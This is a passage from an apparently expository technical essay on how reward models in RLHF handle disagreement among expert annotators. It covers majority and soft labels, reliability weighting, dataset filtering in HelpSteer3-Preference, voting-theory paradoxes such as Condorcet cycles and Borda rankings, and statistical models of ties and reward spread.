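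Jha does not report how often ordinary annotators were unanimous, but the other results suggest an upper limit. Both groups were unanimous on 27.6% of pairs, which is 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed. If the pairs that are easy for experts are also easier for everyone else, ordinary annotators agreed with each other on at most 55% of all pairs. In that case, they were at most slightly more consistent than the experts, who agreed on about 50%, and may have been less consistent.

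When each group was unanimous on a pair, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this as evidence that the choice of annotators changes individual labels. But groups of two often differ by chance. If all annotators, expert or not, independently picked the more popular answer 80% of the time, two unanimous groups would choose opposite winners 11% of the time, which is slightly more than the 9.2% observed.

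Jha's test of automatic judges is better evidence of a real difference between experts and ordinary annotators. Three language models each matched the ordinary annotators' majority more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to noise in the labels, but withdrew that explanation because the more consistent judges showed a smaller gap, and the cause remains unknown. Averages can hide such differences, since a ranking of six models was the same with either group's labels. A reward model learns from individual labels, so the matching rankings are only weak evidence that it would turn out the same with either group.

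Experts also seem to hold their views more firmly on their own subject. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered 151 points on which their judgement of a research report differed from a model's. They deferred to the model less often when the question was within their specialty than when it was only close to it. This firmness is useful if the model is wrong, but it also makes two specialists who start from different standards less likely to reach agreement through discussion.

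Shared training may matter more for agreement than expertise does. The writers came from similar programmes and judged a quality that those programmes teach. The psychiatrists had different specialties and orientations, and MultiPref selected its experts by degree rather than by a common approach. A developer could probably get more consistent labels by hiring experts who trained together, but a reward model trained on those labels would learn that one group's standards.

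## Combining the labels of experts who disagree

Suppose five experts compare outputs A and B, and three prefer A while two prefer B. Each common method for turning these five labels into training data rests on a different assumption about why the experts disagree.

| Method | What a 3–2 vote for A becomes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for A | One answer is right, and each expert is more likely than not to find it |
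| Discarding contested pairs | Nothing | A split vote has little to teach the reward model |
| Adjudication | A senior expert's choice | The senior expert's standard should decide |
| Reliability weighting | A probability that A is right | One answer is right, and patterns of agreement reveal who tends to find it |
| Soft label | A target of 0.6 for A | The reward model should learn the split itself |
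| Separate models | One label for A in some models, one for B in others | The developer knows who gave each label and whose view to apply later |

### Majority labels and soft labels

A soft label is the share of annotators who preferred an output. If g is the reward gap between A and B, the loss for the 3–2 vote is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(g) = -0.6\log\sigma(g) - 0.4\log\sigma(-g)$$

This loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, which gives a gap of g = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Training on separate labels in the same ratio produces the same gap.

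A majority label leaves out the two votes for B, so the loss is −log σ(g) and the best-fitting gap is infinite, as with unanimous labels. The size of the gradient falls from 0.40 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap. A 5–0 vote produces the same label, so the reward model cannot learn which vote was close.

In practice the gap stays finite, because training stops early and the reward model uses the same parameters to score many pairs, but majority labels still make it too large. Suppose 60% of all experts prefer explicit code, and a different panel of five experts votes on each of several thousand pairs like A and B. The explicit program wins the vote in 68.3% of panels. A reward model that treats these pairs alike will learn a gap of about 0.77 from the majority labels, almost twice the 0.41 it would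 learn from soft labels.

Majority voting works best when the experts make occasional, unrelated mistakes about a question with a right answer. If each of five experts has an 80% chance of noticing that D loses the order of the list, the majority is right 94% of the time. When the experts differ in taste, a majority label records only which taste was more common on the panel.

Soft labels, by contrast, preserve errors along with real differences. They are also imprecise with so few experts. If experts as a whole were evenly divided between A and B, a panel of five would still vote 5–0 or 4–1 for one of them more than a third of the time.

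### Adjudication and separate models

Adjudication gives a senior expert the final say on the pairs that divided the others. This makes sense if the senior expert can point to an error the others missed. Otherwise, the labels on the hardest pairs reflect that expert's taste. The psychiatrist who put safety first and the one who wanted every reply to mention that it came from an AI would have disagreed with each other on many replies if asked to adjudicate.

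Experts who disagree can also discuss their labels. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite figures from the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues. Annotators agreed 72% of the time, and taking the most common of three labels raised this to 77%. When the project's researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that gain probably came from people pointing out what others had missed and some from people giving way, but the final labels do not show how much came from each.

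A developer can also avoid combining the labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that group annotators by background or by their pattern of choices, and train a reward model for each group. Another method fits a small set of reward models without grouping annotators, so that the models' combined choices match the observed split. For A and B, one model might reward explicit code and another short code. The developer could then show users both programs, let them choose a style, or alternate between the two.

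These methods need more than one label per person and a record of who gave each label. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of types, under certain assumptions about the form of their preferences.

### Weighting experts by estimated reliability

Some experts are more careful than others, and a developer may want to give the careful ones' votes more weight without knowing in advance who they are. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for medical records in which several clinicians had assessed the same patients. The method estimates the right answers and the clinicians' error rates together, using each to improve the other.

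Suppose three experts label 20 pairs and all agree on 12. Expert 3 disagrees with the other two on five pairs, Expert 1 on two and Expert 2 on one. A simplified version of the method, with a single accuracy for each expert, works as follows.

1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as a provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each expert's accuracy as the share of pairs on which they gave that answer. Expert 1 scores 0.90, Expert 2 scores 0.95 and Expert 3 scores 0.75.
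3. Convert each accuracy a into odds, a/(1 − a), which gives 9, 19 and 3. For each pair, multiply the odds of the experts who chose one output and divide by the odds of those who chose the other. When Expert 2 dissents, the odds that the majority is right are 9 × 3 / 19, or about 1.4, which is a probability of 0.59.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each answer in proportion to its probability of being right.
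5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The accuracies settle at 0.86, 0.98 and 0.71.

| Vote | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 12 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Expert 3 dissents | 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Expert 1 dissents | 2 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Expert 2 dissents | 1 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Expert 2's lone vote outweighs the other two. The full method estimates a table of error rates for each annotator instead of a single accuracy, so it can also correct for habits such as favouring the output on the left.

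The calculation uses only the experts' agreement with one another. It assumes that every pair has one right answer and that the experts' errors are unrelated. If Experts 1 and 2 prefer explicit code and Expert 3 prefers short code, Expert 3's accuracy of 0.71 measures how unusual that preference is on the panel. Two experts who learned the same bad habit from the same teacher would look reliable because they agree with each other.

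It is safer to estimate reliability from repeated pairs or from pairs with a known answer, such as A and D, because neither test penalises an expert for unusual taste.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference combines its labels

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to HelpSteer2-Preference, is a well-documented example of these choices in a large expert dataset. It contains about 40,000 comparisons, including 8,857 on code and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Annotators for code needed work experience in software engineering, and those for STEM needed a relevant degree. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0 for ties.

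The team then removed any pair for which at least one annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three labels closest to one another. If those three differed by more than 2 points, the team dropped the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs that came out at 0 stayed in the published dataset, but the team did not train reward models on them.

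| Original labels | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Average 1.67, rounded to 2 |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | Average 0.33, rounded to 0, so not used for training |
| −2, 2, 2 | −2, 2, 2 | Range of 4, so dropped |

In the top row, three experts preferred the second response and two preferred the first. The two minority labels are discarded, and the reward model learns that the second response is "better" rather than "slightly better". The average of all five labels is 0.4, which would have rounded to 0 and kept the pair out of training.

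Under this rule, every label used to train a reward model comes from three experts who favoured the same response. If three labels fall on both sides of zero and lie within 2 points of each other, they must be a mixture of −1 and 1, and their average always rounds to 0. The rule therefore works as a majority vote that requires at least three experts on one side. A pair with a 2–1 split is never used to train the reward model, but a pair with a 3–2 split can be, so whether a contested pair is used depends partly on how many experts labelled it.

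This also explains the dataset's very high agreement. The team reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 overall and 0.897 for code, and credits the filtering as well as strict recruitment and quality control. In the 3–2 example, six of the ten pairs of experts disagree about which response is better before filtering, and none do afterward. We can therefore learn little about the original labels from these kappa values. In an extreme case, if five people each tossed a coin to choose between −2 and 2, at least three would always get the same result. The filter would then keep three identical labels for every pair of responses, and kappa would be exactly 1.

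HelpSteer2-Preference, which used similar filtering, has a kappa of 0.878. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.389 for the unfiltered ratings in HelpSteer2. Filtering probably explains much of this difference, but it may not explain all of it because the two figures come from different label formats.

The team also settled some disagreements in advance by instructing code annotators, in its guidelines, to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. Programmers who judge comments by their own taste disagree almost as much as if they rated at random, so this instruction may well have made the labels more consistent but also built one view of comments into the reward model.

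The best of the resulting reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test that covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, about 10 points above earlier models. A reward model trained on heavily filtered data can therefore do well on pairs where one answer is better, but this score is not evidence that it handles pairs like A and B sensibly.

### When majorities form a cycle

So far the experts have voted on one pair of outputs. When they vote on three or more, combining their votes creates a problem that more careful labelling cannot solve. Suppose three experts rank the duplicate-removal solutions as follows.

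| | First | Second | Third | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | A | B | C | Wants fast code, then explicit code |
| Expert 2 | B | C | A | Wants short code |
| Expert 3 | C | A | B | Wants code that handles nested lists, then explicit code |

Each expert's ranking is consistent, but two of the three experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No output beats both of the others, and any ranking of the three contradicts the majority on at least one pair. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three outputs the same reward, as it does for any evenly balanced cycle.

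Equal rewards leave the outcome to chance. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trained a small language model on 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours whose supporters' preferences formed such a cycle. After standard RLHF, the model always gave the same colour, presumably because that colour had gained a tiny advantage during training.

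As the number of outputs grows, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 1, even with just three annotators, according to a result cited in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). But many of these cycles may not matter. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that one output can beat all others by majority vote even if there is a cycle among the others. For example, a cycle among three poor programs does no harm if everyone prefers a fourth.

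### When the majority's choice gets a lower reward

The reward model can depart from the majority even without a cycle. Suppose three experts rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2. It therefore wins every majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. B loses to A but beats C by 5 to 0. If each expert's preference between two outputs counts as one win, B has 7 wins, A has 6 and C has 2.

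If the reward model trains on all 15 labels, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Pair | Experts who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest reward although most experts prefer A. If the experts had compared only A and B, A's reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's. Adding C reverses the order, even though no expert changed their preference between A and B.

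Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count. This voting rule scores each output by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another output. Here the scores are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the output with the larger share of wins has the larger reward. At the best fit, each output's predicted share of wins must equal its actual share, since otherwise changing its reward would reduce the loss. The predicted share rises with the reward, so an output that wins a larger share must have a larger reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a separate reward for each output, and comparisons drawn in the same way for all outputs.

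Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the same pattern of votes with colours. When they offered two colours, the RLHF-trained model chose the majority's favourite. When they added a third that nobody ranked first, the model switched to the colour with 7 wins and gave it almost all the probability. The experiment used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it confirms the theorem under ideal conditions but does not show how often such reversals happen with real outputs.

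B is not clearly the wrong result. Two of the five experts rank A last of the three outputs and none ranks B last, so B may well be the better choice for a programming assistant that serves all five. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. Critics usually object that this rewards bland outputs over distinctive ones.

I think a more serious problem is that Borda counts depend on which outputs happen to be in the sample. Suppose the policy generates three near-copies of B with different variable names, and the experts are evenly split between B and each copy. If a tie counts as half a win, A now has 15 wins and B has 14.5, so A gets the higher reward. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy that gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble others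 in the sample, but this requires defining a measure of resemblance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three experts who favour A falsely ranked C above B, A would have 6 wins, C 5 and B 4, and A would get the highest reward. Paid annotators rarely know enough about the other votes to try this, but experts with a professional stake in the result might.

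### Majority labels follow a different voting rule

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training, instead of using soft labels, replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority votes they win. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. Soft labels take the size of each majority into account, while majority labels guarantee that a Condorcet winner, if one exists, gets the highest reward.

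Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical failings. In most datasets only one person labels each pair, so every label is already all-or-nothing, like a majority label. They prove that the reward model then gives the highest reward to any output that wins all its comparisons.

But that output wins among the labels, and it may not be the majority's choice among the experts. Suppose each of the three pairs is labeled by one expert, drawn separately at random from the five. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. A, the majority's choice, is therefore less likely to win than B, which also beats A under the Borda rule. The result of Xiao and colleagues gives more support to taking majority votes from a panel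 than to asking one expert per pair.

### Impossibility results and replies

One might hope for a rule that avoids all these problems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain why none exists, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets these conditions:

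- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.

Arrow proved that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which the result always matches one person's ranking. Adjudication is a dictatorship if a senior expert votes along with the others and decides every pair on which they differ, because the final ranking is then always the senior expert's own.

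Every other rule must violate at least one of the conditions, and most violate the last. The choice of rule can then change which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues apply three well-known voting rules to the same 23 rankings of three options, and each rule puts a different option first.

A further difficulty is that real reward models compute rewards from features of the text, using parameters shared by all outputs, instead of assigning each output its own reward. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can then rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A, which the Borda rule never does.

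A simplified example from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this happens with a single expert. The expert compares three programs on speed and clarity, and cares mostly about clarity. One program is much faster than the other two, which are almost identical except that one is slightly clearer and slightly slower. Of those two, the expert prefers the clearer one. If the total size of the weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on speed, because a large difference in speed separates the fast program from both of the others. The fitted model then ranks the two similar programs the wrong way round. With several experts, no explicit limit is needed, because conflicting labels penalise large reward gaps and so restrict the weights.

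Majority labels do not solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that chooses a weighted-sum reward using only majority preferences must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. They designed a more complicated rule that respects both, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than Bradley-Terry training. Larger models do not rule out the problem either, because Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks of any fixed width. Their examples need more outputs as the reward function becomes more flexible, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These proofs show that the failure can occur but do not establish how often it does.

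Hollender and Kraiczy also find that training a weighted-sum reward preserves unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, the differences are equally large, and some further assumptions hold. For code, this suggests including pairs that differ only in clarity, so that pairs with large differences in speed don't dominate.

Other replies question whether voting axioms are the right test. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* instead measures how useful the trained model is to people on average. It proves that RLHF comes close to the best possible result if the compared outputs are distributed like those of the model before RLHF, and that the shortfall is moderate unless the two distributions differ greatly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when disagreement affects all outputs in the same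 way. That condition fails for A and B if experts differ over brevity much more than over other qualities.

Unlike most elections, a model can give different answers on different occasions. A maximal lottery is a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats in a majority comparison. It always chooses a Condorcet winner if one exists, and in the three-expert cycle it chooses A, B and C a third of the time each. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that a family of training methods called Nash learning from human feedback aims for this mixture. In their experiments, it produced the majority's favourite colour in the five-person example and an even mixture in the cycle. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that adding a KL penalty improves the properties of maximal lotteries, while the Borda rule still fails key axioms with the penalty. If all three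 programs are acceptable, varying between them seems a reasonable response to an even split.

### What happens when developers discard contested pairs

Discarding contested pairs also affects the ranking, so it doesn't avoid the choice between these rules. In the five-expert example, suppose everyone also prefers A, B and C to the incorrect solution D. Discarding every 3–2 vote removes all the evidence that most experts prefer A. The remaining labels favour A, B and C over D, and B over C. With the usual small penalty on large scores, B gets the highest reward, because it has one more win than A and neither has a loss.

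The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to discard comparisons that labellers disagree on. Gooding and Mansoor took comparisons of summaries that more than one person had labelled and built four training sets of 2,000 each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's spread of agreement, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set that matched the original spread produced the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced by far the least accurate.

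The choice of pairs also changed what the models learned. Gooding and Mansoor measured the rank correlation between the models' rewards and experts' ratings of news summaries. A correlation of 1 means that both put the summaries in the same order.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
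| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on easy pairs was best at factual consistency, while the one trained on the full spread was better at judging whether a summary was well organised and covered the important points. This fits the idea that people readily agree about errors, and that subtler qualities only show up in harder comparisons. But the random sample should also have contained a range of agreement, and the model trained on it performed considerably differently from the one trained on the full spread, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is unsurprising, because a single label on an evenly split pair is close to random. This result is evidence against training on such pairs alone, but does not show that adding them to other data does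 harm.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied data without repeated labels. They trained ten reward models on the same conversations from Anthropic's public dataset and used the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers to estimate how strongly people would prefer the chosen one. For about a quarter of the pairs, the gap was negative, meaning the models on average gave a higher reward to the answer the annotator had rejected.

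They then sorted the pairs by this gap, divided them into ten groups and trained a new model on each.

| Pairs, from the lowest gap to the highest | Effect of training on a group of these pairs alone |
|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | Accuracy below chance |
| Next 20% | Accuracy of about 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Useful, although the top 10% led to overfitting |

In one pair from the ambiguous middle, a user wanted help with a running routine. One answer asked what kind of running interested the user, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. Both answers are acceptable, and the average gap was 0.003.

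The team kept the weak pairs and converted each pair's average gap into a soft label. The target was about 0.5 for the two questions about running. In another pair, the annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to detailed advice on studying for a test. The average gap there was −5.86, so the target was 0.003, which nearly reverses the human label. The team reports more stable training and better final models.

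Reversing that label seems right, but the same procedure can erase legitimate minority preferences. The ten models learned what most annotators liked, so a label from an annotator with a different standard also looks like an error. GPT-4's choices matched only 16% of the labels in the group with the lowest gaps, which the researchers take as confirmation that those labels were wrong. But its choices would be just as likely to match the majority's on a matter of taste.

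Both experiments used summaries or general conversations, and neither used specialists to label the training pairs. Their results support removing or correcting labels that are probably mistakes. When experts have good reasons to rank two correct programs differently, a developer has more reason to keep every vote and record who cast it. The developer can still compute a majority label from those votes later, but could not recover votes that had been discarded.

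## Reward models that represent ties and disagreement

A developer who keeps every expert's vote still needs a reward model that can use the votes. If experts are divided over programs A and B, the model should give the two similar rewards or signal the division in some other way, but standard reward models do neither.

Zhang and colleagues showed this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they had sorted by cause. For each dataset, they trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some on majority labels and some on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 other pairs. The models favoured one output in a contested pair about as strongly as they favoured the preferred output in a pair on which annotators agreed.

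Using every label made the reward model less confident on contested and uncontested pairs alike, although it should have narrowed the score gaps mainly on contested ones. On MultiPref, the average probability that the model gave to its higher-scoring output fell from 0.79 to 0.67 when annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 when most of them had declared a tie.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward gap as a detector, treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement. They looked for pairs with strong preferences on both sides and measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random contested pair a higher disagreement score than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400. All four were at or below chance, so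 contested pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than agreed ones. This may be because the responses in contested pairs often differ conspicuously in length or format, and a reward model may reward such differences heavily.

### A tie as a third outcome

Many datasets contain ties that the Bradley-Terry model cannot use. *ResponseRank*, for example, drops ties from MultiPref before training, although they make up 26% of the annotations. More than fifty years ago, statisticians worked out two ways to include ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies both to language models.

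Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. In their model, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold, log ν. If g is the reward gap between A and B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(g - \log\nu), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-g - \log\nu)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie.

Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement. He wanted the odds of a win for A against a win for B to stay exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many ties there are. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

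$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g} + 2\nu e^{-g/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-g/2}}{1 + e^{-g} + 2\nu e^{-g/2}}$$

In both models, ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good outputs tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. A developer could also tune ν. With the rewards from the duplicate-removal example, the models predict the following labels.

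| Pair | Reward gap | Bradley-Terry: win, loss | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal outputs | 0 | 50%, 50% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| A and B | 0.4 | 60%, 40% | 33%, 49%, 18% | 30%, 50%, 20% |
| A and D | 3.2 | 96%, 4% | 89%, 10%, 1% | 69%, 28%, 3% |

The models give nearly the same predictions for A and B but not for A and D. Davidson's formula still predicts that more than a quarter of experts will call a correct and an incorrect program equal, so a developer whose experts rarely miss such errors would need a smaller ν or the Rao-Kupper model.

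During training, a tie label pulls the gap towards zero, whichever output scores higher. At a gap of 0.4, the strength of this pull is 0.15 under Rao-Kupper and 0.05 under Davidson. A label preferring A widens the gap with a strength of 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.45 under Davidson, so it takes several tie labels to offset one clear preference.

### What forcing or discarding ties does to the rewards

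Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate what goes wrong if experts judge as Rao and Kupper describe but the labelling tool has no tie option. They assume that experts who see a tie choose at random. For A and B, 33% of experts prefer A and half of the undecided 49% also pick it, so A gets about 57% of the labels. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels learns a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.40. In general, the learned gap is

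$$\hat g = g + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-g}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-g}}$$

The added term always pulls the gap towards zero, and with ν = 3 the term is never larger than 0.51. The better output therefore keeps the higher reward, and best-of-n sampling would choose the same program. The shrinkage matters more in reinforcement learning, where training balances the reward against the KL penalty.

Discarding ties causes a different error. The same calculation for both models, starting from a true gap of 0.40, gives these results.

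| Treatment of ties | Gap learned if experts follow Rao-Kupper | Gap learned if experts follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the correct model with ties | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Make undecided experts choose at random | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Discard ties and fit Bradley-Terry | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Whether it is safe to discard ties depends on how experts arrive at them. If experts mark a tie when the difference is too small to notice, the remaining labels exaggerate the gap between the outputs.

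The experiments by Liu and colleagues are less convincing than their mathematics. They had no human-labelled data with ties, so they asked two language models whether the answers in each pair from Anthropic's public dataset were equally good. Llama 3 70B labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553, at most about 2% of the more than 160,000 pairs and far below the share in MultiPref. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a tie-aware version of DPO and compared it with ordinary DPO. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties in the training data rose. Its lead was largest when the data contained only ties, a training set no developer would choose.

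Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets that have no tie labels. It raised a very small model's accuracy on test pairs from 53% to 60%, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with it beat ordinary DPO in 56% or 54% of decided comparisons, depending on the judge. But the published algorithm appears to correct in the wrong direction. It enlarges the model's gap before putting it into the loss, so the loss reaches its minimum at a smaller gap. For A and B with ν = 3, that gap would be about 0.23, further from 0.40 than the uncorrected 0.30. The improvement may therefore have another cause.

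Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that tie labels teach a model to recognise ties. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference, and paired the two with the closest scores as a tie. They then classified new pairs by applying the Rao-Kupper formula to the rewards implied by the trained policies.

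| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87% | 33% |
| Clear and tied pairs, each with a winner | 72% | 62% |
| Clear and tied pairs, with a tie outcome | 75% | 72% |

The model trained without tied pairs gave such pairs large reward gaps in arbitrary directions. The average gap was near zero, but the standard deviation was 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the model with a tie outcome. But these ties came from an automatic score, and an expert comparing two programs may call a tie for reasons that no such score captures.

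Explicit tie models remain uncommon, but *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the Rao-Kupper formula to turn the results of a tournament between arguments into training rewards. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in simulated puzzles, found no consistent difference between discarding exact ties and giving them a target of 0.5.

### A tie is not a split vote

Suppose a hundred experts compare two programs and may declare a tie. The following three groups have very different opinions.

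| Group | First program better | Tie | Second program better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds the programs equal | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Half find them equal, the rest lean slightly either way | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Two camps with firm and opposite standards | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The best-fitting gap is zero in all three cases. With the values of ν above, both tie models also predict the same labels for all three (25, 50 and 25), because ν is one number for the whole dataset. Fitting ν to the data would not solve this if the dataset contains all three kinds of pair.

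Developers need to distinguish ties from disagreement because they call for different behaviour. If everyone finds two programs equally good, the policy can write either one. If users are evenly split, either program will disappoint half of them, and it may be better to offer a choice. Averaging the votes loses this distinction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) aims to model disagreement, yet its data preparation counts each tie as half a vote for each side and discards pairs that average 0.5. This removes both a pair with ten ties and a pair with a five-five split from the training data.

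Automatic judges also treat ties and disagreement differently. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of MultiPref answers and allowed it to call a tie. The model often identified ties but treated disagreement as a clear win, naming a winner for 43% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie, 73% of those on which they agreed, and 76% of those where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

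### Rewards with a spread

One way to represent a split is to give each output a range of rewards instead of a single number. In the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output. The mean stands for the output's typical value, and the standard deviation for how much that value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging. If the rewards of A and B follow independent bell curves, then

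$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the ratio of the gap to the combined spread. A gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 gives A a 60% chance, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Labels on A and B alone therefore cannot separate the gap from the spread, though comparisons with other outputs can help. Labels for the strength of a preference do not necessarily separate them either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that its test of such labels cannot distinguish a larger gap from a larger gap relative to the noise.

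Zhang and colleagues try to set the reward scale by assigning each strength label a fixed range of reward differences. In their mean-and-variance model, an annotator declares a tie if the two rewards differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference beyond that. Training then matches the predicted share of each label to the observed share. It also lets the two rewards rise and fall together when many annotators declare a tie, since people tend to judge similar outputs similarly.

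The fixed distances make a tie and a split look different even when the mean gap is zero in both.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Strongly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Strongly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

For HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each answer separately, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicts how many annotators would give an answer each of the five ratings. They measure how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings, so an answer counts as divisive when both are high.

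| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

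Accuracy here is the share of individual preferences that the model predicts correctly. The mean-and-variance model detects disagreement better than a standard reward model without losing accuracy, while the earlier method is much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained the earlier method without ties or strength labels, as its loss function requires, so it had less information to learn from.

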